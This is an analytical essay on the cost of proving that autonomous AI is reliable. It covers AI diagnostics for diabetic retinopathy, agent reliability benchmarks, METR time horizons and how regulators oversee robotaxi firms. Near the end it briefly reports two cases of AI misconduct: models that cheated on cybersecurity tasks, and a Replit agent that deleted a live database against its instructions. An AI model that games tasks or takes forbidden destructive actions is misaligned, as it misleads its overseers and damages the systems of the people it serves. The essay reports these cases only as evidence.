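A low proof cost helps to explain why there are so many makers, as the square-root formula predicts. But the FDA can accept limited evidence partly because most of these devices give their output to a clinician, who decides what to do. This is true of nearly all the products that Innolitics describes from the second quarter of 2026. The program for Parkinson's disease, for example, may be used only to supplement a neurologist's assessment. The large number of makers is therefore evidence about assisted deployment, and the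 cost of autonomy has to be estimated from the few products that work without a clinician.

### IDx-DR and its trial

In diabetic retinopathy, high blood sugar damages blood vessels in the retina, which can lead to blindness. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye exams as often as they should. The program IDx-DR looks for the disease in photographs taken at an ordinary doctor's office. If it finds more than a mild case, the office refers the patient to an eye specialist without a clinician reading the photographs first.

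*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested IDx's diagnostic program on 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. The sites' own staff photographed the patients' eyes for the program after about four hours of training. For comparison, expert photographers took wider, three-dimensional images of the same eyes and scans of the retina's layers, which a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded. Abràmoff and several of the other researchers had ties to IDx.

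Complete results were available for 819 people:

| Specialist centre's grading | IDx-DR found disease | IDx-DR found none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild disease | 173 | 25 | 198 |
| Mild disease or none | 65 | 556 | 621 |

Sensitivity is the share of sick patients that a test detects, and specificity is the share of healthy ones that it clears. After statistical adjustment, IDx-DR's sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%, above the targets of 85% and 82.5% that its makers had discussed with the FDA. It detected all 16 patients with the most advanced form of the disease.

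Forty people had no completed grading from the centre. If IDx-DR had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7% and its specificity 89.8%. The program also could not read the photographs of 33 people whom the centre had graded.

The required reliability was very low by the standards of driverless cars. A program that misses 13% of cases has a sensitivity of 87%, which is less than one nine. To show a sensitivity of 99.9% by the rule of three, IDx would have had to test 3,000 patients with the disease and miss none. About a quarter of the people in the trial had the disease, so IDx would have had to test about 12,500 people in total. At an assumed $5,000 a person, the trial would have cost $62 million instead of $4.5 million.

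The researchers also recruited some participants from a group more likely to have the disease. About 32% of this group had it, compared with 19% of the others. Without this targeted recruitment, they would have needed results from about 1,020 people, instead of 819, to find as many cases.

A low threshold was defensible because the alternative was poor. In three earlier studies, eye specialists who examined patients directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by a similar standard, and many patients had no exam at all. A patient whom the program wrongly clears can also be tested again the following year, before the disease has done its worst damage, whereas a self-driving car that fails to see a truck can crash before anyone corrects the error.

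The FDA authorised IDx-DR through the De Novo route in April 2018, for adults aged 22 or over with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency had authorised in any field of medicine.

Results in ordinary use depend on whether the photographs are usable. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* compared the program with eye specialists' examinations. Among patients with usable images, the program's sensitivity for severe disease was 94.4% and its specificity was 90.5%. Both figures fell when the researchers included patients whose eyes staff could not photograph or whose images the program could not analyse.

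### How much money the makers had

IDx later renamed itself Digital Diagnostics and its program LumineticsCore. It raised $33 million in 2018 (Olsen, *Digital Diagnostics scores $75M to advance AI-backed diagnostic tech*) and another $75 million in 2022, bringing its total to just over $130 million (Digital Diagnostics, 2022). It had therefore raised at most about $55 million when its program was authorised. Cruise lost about 70 times as much in the four years before it began charging for driverless rides.

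The $55 million does not include some of the research behind the program. Abràmoff worked at the University of Iowa, and scientific papers had described the algorithm's development over almost two decades. University research lowered the firm's engineering cost, and other firms could read the same papers.

A smaller company, Eyenuk, followed with its EyeArt retinal program, which the FDA cleared in 2020. Eyenuk raised $26 million in 2022, for a total of over $43 million, according to Eyenuk (2022), so it had raised only about $17 million when EyeArt was cleared. Eyenuk applied through the 510(k) route, with IDx-DR as the predicate, but still ran its own trial.

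Eyenuk reports a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 88% for EyeArt, according to *Artificial intelligence in managing retinal disease*. If the two trials were comparable, EyeArt would miss about a third as many cases as IDx-DR, although Eyenuk had raised about a third as much money as IDx-DR's maker. The trials used different patients, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but these results do not fit the first view's prediction that richer firms have more reliable products.

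AEYE Health, an Israeli company, also has an authorised retinal program. *AEYE-DS Clinical Trials Published* (2026) reports that the program could read images from 99% of patients with one photograph per eye, on both portable and tabletop cameras. IDx-DR needed two photographs per eye and could read images from 96.1% of patients in its trial. If the patients were similar, AEYE Health's share of unreadable cases was about a quarter of IDx-DR's, which would leave fewer people for a specialist to examine.

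### Autonomy outside eye clinics

Independent certification bodies assess medical devices under EU law. In 2022 Oxipit, then a small Lithuanian company, obtained certification for ChestLink, which reports on a chest X-ray without a radiologist only when it classifies the image as normal with high confidence. It passes all other images to a radiologist.

Danish researchers tested ChestLink on X-rays of 1,529 hospital patients. It correctly cleared 120 of the 429 normal images and wrongly cleared 10 of the 1,100 abnormal ones. A radiologist would still have had to read more than 91% of the images.

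The safety of such a program depends heavily on the setting. In the Danish sample most patients had something abnormal, so ChestLink was wrong about one in 13 of the images it cleared. If 80% of the images were normal, as they might be in a clinic that screens healthy people, then with the same error rates it would be wrong about roughly one in 125. It would also clear 23% of all images instead of 8.5%.

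Programs have also begun to prescribe. In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which software from the startup Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, excluding controlled substances such as strong painkillers. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the program handles that class alone. By the rule of three, 250 renewals without an error would rule out only error rates above 1.2%, with 95% confidence. This is far weaker evidence than a regulator would want for a rare but fatal drug interaction, so much of the safety must come from the choice of drugs and from a doctor having already prescribed them once.

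Some home tests also give results directly to patients. In May 2026 the FDA cleared one from Visby Medical that detects flu and Covid in a nasal swab. The table compares the decisions these products automate with those left to clinicians.

| Product | What it decides alone | What it leaves to a clinician |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR, EyeArt and AEYE-DS | Whether a person with diabetes should see an eye specialist | Further examination and treatment |
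| ChestLink | That a chest X-ray shows nothing abnormal | Every other X-ray |
| Doctronic's program | Whether to renew certain prescriptions | First prescriptions, excluded drugs and difficult cases |
| Visby Medical's test | Whether a swab shows flu or Covid | Treatment |

### Referral as a fallback

All these products avoid most rare cases by narrowing their operating domain. IDx-DR checks for only one disease. In its trial, it did not flag 13 people with signs that can indicate macular degeneration, another cause of blindness, or six with a feature that can indicate glaucoma. A specialist might have noticed these, but the trial did not count them as failures because the program was not meant to detect them.

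Autonomous medical products also hand over many cases. Of the 852 trial participants whom the specialist centre graded, IDx-DR would have sent 238 to a specialist because it found disease and 33 because it could not read their photographs. That is 32%, although the share would be lower among ordinary patients, because the trial deliberately included more people at high risk. A robotaxi company that handed over cases this often would need a huge staff of remote assistants. The maker of a retinal program needs none and avoids much of the fallback cost, because eye specialists see the referred patients and charge them or their insurers.

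Referral protects patients only if they go to the appointment. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) reports that people screened with AI support were almost twice as likely as the comparison group to attend follow-up with a specialist. Faster results may therefore make referral work better as well as reducing the number of people who need it.

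The retinal programs are strong evidence for the second view in narrow tasks, because firms with tens of millions of dollars built them, showed that they worked in trials of ordinary size and won permission to deploy them. The programs are much weaker evidence about broad tasks. A program that reported on every kind of scan, normal or abnormal, would meet far more rare diseases, and it would lose much of its value if it referred a third of its patients to somebody else. The cost of proving that such a program works could be closer to that of a driverless car.

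### Payment, adoption and takeovers

Authorisation does not guarantee income. By mid-2024 Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, had set payments for only about ten of the AI devices on the FDA's list, according to trade reporting that IntuitionLabs cites. Autonomous retinal exams have an advantage because they have their own billing code. Digital Diagnostics advertises that clinics can use this code to claim payment for *LumineticsCore* exams.

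The number of exams matters as much as the price. In a hypothetical example, a maker that has spent $55 million and keeps $20 from each exam after running costs must sell 2.75 million exams to recover its money. If 1,000 clinics each do five exams a day, 250 days a year, that takes just over two years. At one exam a day, it takes 11 years, and investors may give up before then.

Adoption so far has been moderate. Fortune reported that by March 2024 the three makers of retinal programs had sold systems to hundreds of practices. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* cites a later claim by Digital Diagnostics that its program was in over 1,000 clinics. The company accepts contractual liability for the program's diagnoses. This removes one reason for a clinic to refuse the program, but exposes a small maker to the risk of a few large claims.

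Fortune also reported that a few dozen companies had done research on AI eye exams for diabetic retinopathy. Most had therefore not reached the American market by then. Some may have failed to make their programs accurate enough, while others may have run short of money for a trial or thought they were unlikely to be paid.

Large firms can also buy the companies that succeed. GE HealthCare (2025) says that its total on the FDA's list includes products from Caption Health, MIM Software and other firms it acquired, and that it aims for more than 200 authorisations by 2028. GE HealthCare also agreed to pay $2.3 billion for Intelerad, which makes medical imaging software, and DeepHealth bought the AI firm iCAD for $110 million, according to BioWorld. In May 2026 Roche moved to buy PathAI, which applies AI to tissue samples, for up to $1.05 billion, according to Indian Pharma Post.

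Takeovers can concentrate a market that many small firms were able to enter. A large scanner maker already has sales staff in most hospitals, so it can sell a start-up's program more widely than the start-up could. But investors are also more willing to pay for a new firm's trials if the firm might later be bought.

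## Software agents: whether money buys reliability

The makers of retinal programs had to build a system before they could deploy one. A business that wants a software agent can rent a model from a builder and pay by use, so it avoids most of the engineering cost. Money could still buy reliability, because a richer builder might train more reliable models, and a richer deployer might pay for a better model, more computing on each task or more testing.

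### Fifteen models and twelve measures

Rabanser and colleagues ran each of 15 models five times on every task in two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent talks to customers, changes bookings and issues refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors such as wrong answer keys. GAIA has 165 questions that an agent answers by browsing the web, reading files and combining what it finds.

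The researchers also reworded each instruction in five ways, gave the agent's tools a 20% chance of failing, and changed the format of dates and other data. From the results they calculated twelve measures in four groups:

| Group | What the measures cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency (4) | Whether repeated runs end the same way, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same |
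| Predictability (3) | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is more confident when it succeeds, and a score that combines the two |
| Robustness (3) | Whether the agent still succeeds with failing tools, changed formats and reworded instructions |
| Safety (2) | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how harmful the violations are |

The overall reliability score is the average of the first three groups and runs from 0 to 1. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an average would hide rare but severe failures.

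Outcome consistency, the first measure in the table, has a simple formula. If p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task, its consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

and the final score is the average over all tasks. Suppose a customer is entitled to a refund, and the agent approves it in three runs out of five. Then p is 0.6, and the consistency is (1.2 − 1)² = 0.04. Four approvals would give 0.36. Five would give 1, and so would none, because the measure ignores whether the agent is right.

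Consistency matters because a firm can choose which tasks to give an agent. Two agents could each succeed 60% of the time but differ in consistency. One might solve the same 60 tasks out of 100 on every run, so the firm could give it those tasks and keep the rest for its staff. The other might have a 60% chance of success on every task, so the firm couldn't safely leave it unsupervised on any of them.

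### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases, but reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The three companies' models scored similarly, which Rabanser and colleagues interpret as an industry-wide plateau. Paying for a larger model did not always help. Smaller models were often at least as consistent, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task and so vary more from run to run.

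The research group's dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, averages the two benchmarks. Accuracy ranges from 16.7% for the weakest model to 80.0% for the strongest, while reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. In late November 2026 the dashboard had no model newer than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so it cannot show whether the models released that autumn follow the same pattern. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

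Agents can become more useful even when their reliability scores stay flat. The least accurate model on GAIA answered 12.9% of questions correctly and tied for the highest outcome consistency, according to Princeton's *Benchmark*. Another was right only 25.7% of the time but had an overall reliability of 0.82. GPT-5.5 was right 62.8% of the time and had a reliability of 0.79, according to Princeton's *Agent*. A business would still choose GPT-5.5 for almost any job, because an agent that consistently fails is of little use.

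### Whether the companies still score alike

The more recent *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from the same three companies on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four, and those in the same family differ only in surface details. People working without tools answered 91% of the original prompts correctly in one attempt.

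Kelly and colleagues ran every prompt six times and used the results to estimate how often a model would succeed in all of 16 tries, four at each prompt in a family. The five best models succeeded in 96% to 98% of single tries but averaged 86% on this stricter test.

The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, failed 2.2% of single tries. If those failures had been random, it would have passed all 16 tries in about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶). It passed 92.4% of families because it nearly always failed the same prompts. That resembles the first of the two 60% agents, but a deployer would struggle to avoid giving the model the prompts it fails. In most families that a leading model failed, only one prompt caused failures, and the model answered three very similar prompts correctly every time.

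The table shows the share of families in which each company's weakest and strongest tested models would pass all 16 tries.

| Company | Weakest model | Strongest model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Luna, 25.6% | GPT-6.2 Astra, 92.4% |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 18.6% | Gemini 4 Neon, 85.8% |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 5.5, 41.6% | Claude Fable 5.2, 73.7% |

The strongest models from the three companies differ by up to 19 percentage points, while models from a single company differ by 32 to 67 points. A deployer's choice of model therefore matters more than its choice of company. The choice of company still matters, because Claude Fable 5.2 failed about three and a half times as many families as GPT-6.2 Astra. Its score would rise only to 76.9% even if its refusals and unfinished answers were counted as correct.

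Models also differ in how often they cheat. An ordinary success rate can miss this, because a cheating agent may appear to have done the work. The Decoder reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks and found that they cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. Both Anthropic models cheated less often than all three OpenAI models. But OpenAI's best model did better than Anthropic's on Kelly and colleagues' prompts, so neither company leads on every kind of test.

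Kelly and colleagues' results weaken the idea of an industry-wide plateau. GPT-6.2 Astra failed fewer than half as many families as its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and Claude Fable 5.2 failed about half as many as Fable 5.1. The results do not directly contradict Rabanser and colleagues, whose score tries to exclude accuracy, because the new test rewards both accuracy and consistency. The new test also used prompts that earlier models had failed, so failure rates on everyday questions should be lower.

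Different companies' models tend to fail on the same prompts. For one spatial reasoning question with four versions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while the other three versions caused few problems. A firm that used one company's model to check another's would therefore miss some errors.

None of this shows that richer builders make more reliable models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can all spend billions, so the differences between them could come from training methods or priorities. A proper test would include builders with much smaller budgets, such as MiniMax and Z.ai. An older comparison of accuracy gives a hint. Princeton's *GAIA Benchmark* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 both got about 25% of the questions right, although one run cost $1,474 with Claude and $11 with DeepSeek.

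### Paying for more thinking

A deployer can often buy reliability directly, by letting a model reason for longer before it answers. Builders charge for this by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word. Kelly and colleagues compared low and high settings for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon:

| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Average reasoning tokens per answer | 29 | 6,616 |
| Cost at an assumed $10 per million tokens | 0.03 cents | 6.6 cents |
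| Families failed, mathematics and step-by-step rules | 44.9% | 2.5% |
| Families failed, reading images | 33.2% | 30.1% |

Spending about 6.6 cents more per answer cut failures 18-fold on mathematics and step-by-step rules, a gain of more than one nine of reliability. It made almost no difference on images. Some models did not improve overall. Gemini 4 Neon, for example, used over 12 times as many tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest and did no better.

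This kind of spending does little to concentrate deployment among large firms. It is a running cost, and a business that sends a hundred requests a day can choose the same setting as one that sends a million. Large customers may negotiate discounts, but a small firm does not have to raise money in advance or risk losing it if the project fails.

A deployer can also make an agent more reliable by giving it work that doesn't involve images. The nine best models passed 83% to 97% of families that used only text, and 64% to 89% of those that included images. Avoiding images may be possible for an agent that handles refund requests by email, but not for one that assesses photographs of damaged goods.

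### How long a task an agent can finish

Both studies test fairly short tasks. Longer tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task the agent completes at a stated success rate. Length means the time a human expert needs, and the agent is usually several times faster. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert two hours.

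*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures an agent's time horizon. METR times experts on over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It runs the agent six times on each task, then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success, and METR also publishes an 80% horizon, calculated the same way. METR warns that its set of tasks cannot support reliable measurements above 16 hours.

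METR does not publish a 99% horizon, although that would be more useful for autonomous deployment. An accurate figure would need many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time people on. A faulty task would also distort the result much more. If one task in 100 is impossible because of a mistake in its instructions, even a perfect agent cannot score above 99%.

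### Ord's estimate for higher reliability

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offers a way to estimate what METR cannot measure. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human time, and one failure ruins the whole task. Its chance of success then halves over every stretch as long as its 50% horizon. If H is that horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

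0.5^(t/H)

and the longest task that the agent completes with probability p is

H × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

The 99% horizon is ln(0.99)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon, or about 1/69 of it. The table applies the formula to an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the longest that METR can measure reliably.

| Success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Longest task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 16 hours |
| 80% | 1/3 | 5.2 hours |
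| 90% | 1/7 | 2.4 hours |
| 99% | 1/69 | 14 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 83 seconds |
| 99.99% | 1/6,931 | 8 seconds |

Under the formula, each extra nine of reliability beyond 99% cuts the length of task an agent can complete by a factor of about ten. METR found in 2025 that time horizons were doubling every seven months, and a tenfold increase at that pace takes about 23 months. For a task of fixed length, each extra nine would therefore take roughly two years. Karpathy remembers a similar pace at Tesla, though the two estimates have little else in common.

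Ord found that his model fit the results of some agents better than others, and he called for a formal statistical test. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, his model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR measured 15 minutes, a difference within the margin of error.

People also do better on long tasks than the formula predicts. In METR's data, they succeeded on about 50% of tasks that took an hour and a half, so their success rate at 12 hours should have been about 6%, but it was above 20%. They may have been better than agents at noticing and fixing their own mistakes. Or the data may combine skilled people, who succeed even on long tasks, with less skilled people, who fail early.

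A bigger problem is that tasks of equal length are not equally hard. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. In six runs at each task of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance of success had been 50% on each of these tasks, only about 3% of them would have had the same result in all six runs.

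If an agent always fails a few short tasks, its 99% horizon for a randomly chosen task is shorter than the 14 minutes the formula predicts. For a type of task that it always solves, the horizon is longer, perhaps much longer. A deployer that can tell these types apart can get high reliability from an agent with a poor average success rate by assigning it only the types it solves, which is another case of narrowing the operating domain.

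### How businesses put agents to work

Businesses mostly deploy agents under tight restrictions. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which combined a survey of 306 practitioners with 20 case studies, found that 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and that 70% ran on ready-made models that the deployer had prompted but not retrained. Reliability was still the practitioners' biggest difficulty. They had put agents into production by giving them short, limited tasks and keeping people involved, as the second view predicts.

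Ord's formula suggests that agents are more reliable on short tasks. An agent with a 16-hour horizon would have a 99.86% chance of completing a task that takes a clerk two minutes, if METR's results carried over to office work. If a shop used it to decide 10,000 refunds a month, averaging $50 each, about 14 decisions would be wrong. The shop would lose about $700 if each mistake cost the full refund. Clerks who spent two minutes on each request at $30 an hour would cost $10,000.

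This shop doesn't need three nines of reliability to deploy a fully autonomous agent. It can also limit its losses by sending refunds above $200 to a clerk. Rabanser and colleagues found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violations on τ-bench, so this would address a real weakness.

Many businesses can therefore cover the cost of rare cases when they deploy agents for ordinary tasks where losses are small. But they depend on a few suppliers, since few firms can afford the fixed cost of training one of the best models.

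### Cheaper models and the cost of testing

The price of running an agent is falling fast. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. That helps small deployers as much as large ones. It also lowers the cost of showing that an agent is reliable, because a test run costs no more than an ordinary one.

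The table gives the estimated cost of showing, with 95% confidence, that an agent reaches a given success rate. The estimates use the rule of three and assume no failures. The two running costs, 7 cents and $8.93, are what DeepSeek R1 and Claude Opus 4.1 cost per GAIA question. The last column assumes a person paid $30 an hour spends five minutes checking each result.

| Success rate to prove | Clean runs needed | Cheap model | Expensive model | Human checking |
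|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 300 | $20 | $2,700 | $750 |
| 99.9% | 3,000 | $200 | $27,000 | $7,500 |
| 99.99% | 30,000 | $2,000 | $268,000 | $75,000 |
| 99.999% | 300,000 | $20,000 | $2.7 million | $750,000 |

Proving that a software agent is even 99.999% reliable would cost far less than the $550 million needed for 275 million miles of test driving at $2 a mile. If prices kept falling 13-fold a year, the $2.7 million would shrink to about $16,000 in two years. The $750,000 for human checking would not fall with them, so it would soon make up most of the cost.

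Using another model to check the results is cheaper but may not be accurate enough. Kelly and colleagues used a model to grade answers, and an audit found that it might have wrongly marked about 0.3% of all runs as failures. That error hardly matters when the model being tested fails one answer in 20. But at the same error rate, an agent that succeeds 99.9% of the time would appear to fail about four times as often as it does, so people would have to review at least the apparent failures.

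The test tasks also have to resemble the deployer's own work. Running GAIA's 165 questions thousands of times would not show whether an agent handles refunds reliably. Each business has its own policies, databases and customers, so each has to write or collect its own test cases and decide what counts as a correct result. It may have to repeat the tests whenever the builder changes the model. This work does not grow in proportion to the number of customers, so it is a greater burden for a small firm. But a small firm that only wants to demonstrate 99% or 99.9% reliability can probably afford it.

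### Liability and insurance

A deployer is also responsible for its agent's mistakes. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable for wrong information its chatbot had given a customer about a discount. The award was only about 800 Canadian dollars. A business can treat errors of that size as a running cost, like the shop's $700 of mistaken refunds.

Insurance could cover larger losses, but agents that share a model may fail together. Suppose 1,000 businesses each face a 1% chance each year of losing $1 million. An insurer would expect ten claims a year and could cover them by charging each business $10,000 a year, plus a share of its own costs. If the failures were unrelated, more than 20 claims in a year would be very unlikely. But if a third of the businesses used the same model and a faulty update caused the loss at all of them, the insurer would face 333 claims, equal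 to about 33 years of premiums.

An insurer that feared this might cap its payments, exclude losses from model updates or charge much more. Large deployers would face the same chance of a faulty update as small ones, but they could survive a $1 million loss without insurance. A builder could take on the liability instead, as Digital Diagnostics does for its eye program, but it would have to pay for all the related failures. The largest builders are most able to do that, so the arrangement could help small deployers while increasing concentration among builders.

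### Unsupervised work with high stakes

Much, but not all, of what businesses want from agents involves short tasks or small losses. In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that autonomous agents in high-stakes settings need three to five nines of reliability (99.9% to 99.999%) before their unreliability stops mattering. They doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach that level. Like Karpathy, they expect each extra nine to be about as hard to achieve as the last, but they call their findings tentative and accept that faster progress could prove them wrong.

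A firm can often limit the damage an agent's mistakes cause instead of making the agent more reliable. An agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database even though its instructions forbade this. A business can prevent such deletions by denying the agent permission to delete anything, which costs very little and works no matter how often the agent makes mistakes. Delaying large payments by a day gives staff a chance to catch errors before the money goes out.

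These precautions do not help when the dangerous decision is the job itself, as in running an industrial plant or choosing a patient's treatment. The deployer then needs an agent that almost never fails, evidence of its reliability, and enough money or insurance to pay for the remaining failures. Testing for 99.999% reliability might cost up to a few million dollars, which would exclude a corner shop but not a well-funded startup. The larger obstacle is that no model in these studies has shown such reliability on broad tasks, so even a rich deployer cannot buy it.

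Narrow tasks may be different. Doctronic, the startup that renews prescriptions in Utah, works in a field where mistakes can be fatal, but it keeps to a small and fairly safe part of a doctor's job. A large hospital group that wanted an agent to choose new treatments would have far more money but need a much more reliable system.

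## Whether a few large deployers are easier to oversee

A regulator may find a few large firms easier to watch but harder to control. Vipra and Korinek make both arguments about the builders of AI models. Firms in a close race may skimp on safety research and release products too early, so a careful leader with few rivals could give society more time to write rules. AI safety researchers have also argued that a small number of developers would be easier to monitor. But a firm with monopoly profits can use them to build more powerful models faster, and it has more to gain from lobbying. If businesses across much of the economy run on its model, a single error can affect them all.

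The argument about racing depends on the leader being careful. Vipra and Korinek note that some leading firms had promised to put safety first, but that the profit motive could still work against those promises.

### Fewer firms to inspect

Overseeing fewer deployers would need fewer inspectors. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that in October 2026 Anthropic let in six evaluators from METR, which measures agents' time horizons, and gave them access comparable to an employee's. Placing six evaluators at each of four companies would take 24 people, compared with 282 for the 47 language-model developers that the OECD counted. Few people have the skills to do this work.

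METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses in one exercise the risk from AI agents that four companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, use in their own work. The assessment window lasted four weeks.

Fleets of driverless cars offer a similar advantage, according to *Regulating Robotaxis*, a law review article. A fleet owner can follow complicated rules more easily than a private motorist can, and a rule for a few companies meets less resistance than one for tens of millions of drivers. This helps explain why American regulators demand more incident reports from driverless-car developers than from ordinary car owners. The advantage may not last, because new rules become harder to impose once a service is popular. Uber, for example, established itself in many cities before they could enforce their existing rules or write new ones.

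### What Cruise told its regulators

In the autumn of 2023, only Cruise and Waymo could charge for driverless rides in California. Even with so few robotaxi companies to oversee, the state learned late about the most important part of a crash.

On the evening of October 2, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

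Cruise met DMV officials the next day. The DMV said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it heard about the dragging from another government agency. The DMV obtained the full footage on October 13 and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. Its main reasons were that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The lawyers found that Cruise had tried to play the full video, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials at several meetings from seeing it properly. Over 100 employees knew about the dragging before those meetings, yet nobody from Cruise described it to the officials. The lawyers blamed failings including poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. They did not conclude that staff had set out to deceive regulators.

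Cruise's record only partly supports the idea that large firms are more careful because they have more to lose. With billions of dollars and a planned national expansion at stake, Cruise had reason to avoid crashes but also to play them down. It paid $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency for incomplete crash reports, $500,000 to settle a criminal charge of filing a false report, and $112,500 to California's utilities commission. Together these came to about $2.1 million, which Cruise lost about every seven hours in 2023. Losing its permits hurt far more, and only a regulator willing to stop the service could impose that penalty.

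The crash also supports one argument for large fleets. When Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars, it estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury would have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The table shows how long fleets of different sizes would take, on average, to have such a crash.

| Fleet | Miles driven | Average wait for one crash |
|---|---|---|
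| 50 cars | 2.6 million a year | 4 to 38 years |
| Waymo in early 2026 | 4 million a week | 2.5 to 25 weeks |

A small operator could run for years without finding this fault. With Waymo's mileage, it would probably show up within months, but someone would have to get hurt first unless engineers found it in simulation.

### Evidence from somebody else's cameras

Recordings made by people outside the company revealed Waymo's trouble with school buses. American drivers must stop when a school bus extends its stop sign to let children on or off. In October 2025 federal regulators opened an investigation after a video showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus in Atlanta.

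In Austin, school buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing illegally. By late November the school district had counted 19 violations by Waymo's cars since the start of the school year, at least five of them after Waymo said it had updated its software. The district asked the company to keep its cars off the road while children were boarding and leaving buses, and Waymo declined.

In December Waymo filed a recall for 3,067 cars. A recall of driverless software usually means an update, and Waymo had already installed this one by November 17. The buses' cameras kept recording violations after that. In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, opened its own inquiry.

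Waymo's published crash record would not have revealed this problem, because the cars passed the buses without hitting anyone. The district could count the violations because it owned the cameras. If the only recordings had come from Waymo's cars, the district would have depended on the company to find and report its own mistakes.

The fleet's size also made the fault easier to notice. A fleet one-twentieth as large with the same fault would have committed about one violation in those months, and the district might have dismissed it as a fluke.

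But Waymo had so few rivals that regulators had little to compare it with. If several driverless fleets had driven the same streets and only Waymo's cars had kept passing buses, officials could have concluded that the problem was solvable and that Waymo was slow to solve it. Tesla's robotaxis in Austin were a poor comparison because they had employees aboard at the time.

### The same fault in every car

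In December 2023 a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed at an odd angle, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both cars ran the same software, which wrongly predicted where the pickup would go. Two human drivers would have been unlikely to make the same unusual mistake within minutes of each other. The damage was minor, and Waymo recalled the software in 444 cars.

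The average failure rate does not show this danger. Suppose a city has 1,000 robotaxis, and each driving system has a 1% chance per day of a fault that stops every car using it. The table compares one system that runs all the cars with ten independent systems that run 100 cars each.

| | One system | Ten independent systems |
|---|---|---|
| Cars stopped on an average day | 10 | 10 |
| Days a year with at least 100 cars stopped | 3.7 | 35 |
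| Days a year with at least 200 cars stopped | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| Days a year with all 1,000 cars stopped | 3.7 | Almost none |

With ten systems, the city has far more days with a small disruption but almost never loses the whole service. If harm is proportional to the number of stopped cars, the two arrangements do equal harm over a year. But 1,000 stopped cars can block every route a fire engine could take, while 100 may leave one open. If harm rises with the square of the number of stopped cars, the single system does about nine times as much harm over a year.

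The benefit of having ten systems depends on their failing independently. If they do, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is 0.01¹⁰, or one in 100 billion billion. Suppose instead that a tenth of each system's failures have a cause that affects all ten, such as a faulty map from a shared supplier. All 1,000 cars would then stop about once every 1,000 days. That is still only a tenth as often as with a single system, but shared causes would account for practically all the citywide failures. If ten taxi companies licensed the same driving software, all their cars would stop on days when that software failed.

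During San Francisco's power cut in December 2025, any fleet in the city would have faced the same dark traffic signals. Waymo's cars all responded in the same way and overwhelmed its remote staff. A different system might have coped better. Elon Musk said that Tesla's cars were unaffected, but those in San Francisco had people at the wheel, so this is weak evidence about driverless software.

Officials could see from residents' videos that Waymo's cars had stalled, but they needed the company's records to learn why. Waymo's own account was the source for the number of signals the cars had crossed, the surge in requests and the planned software change.

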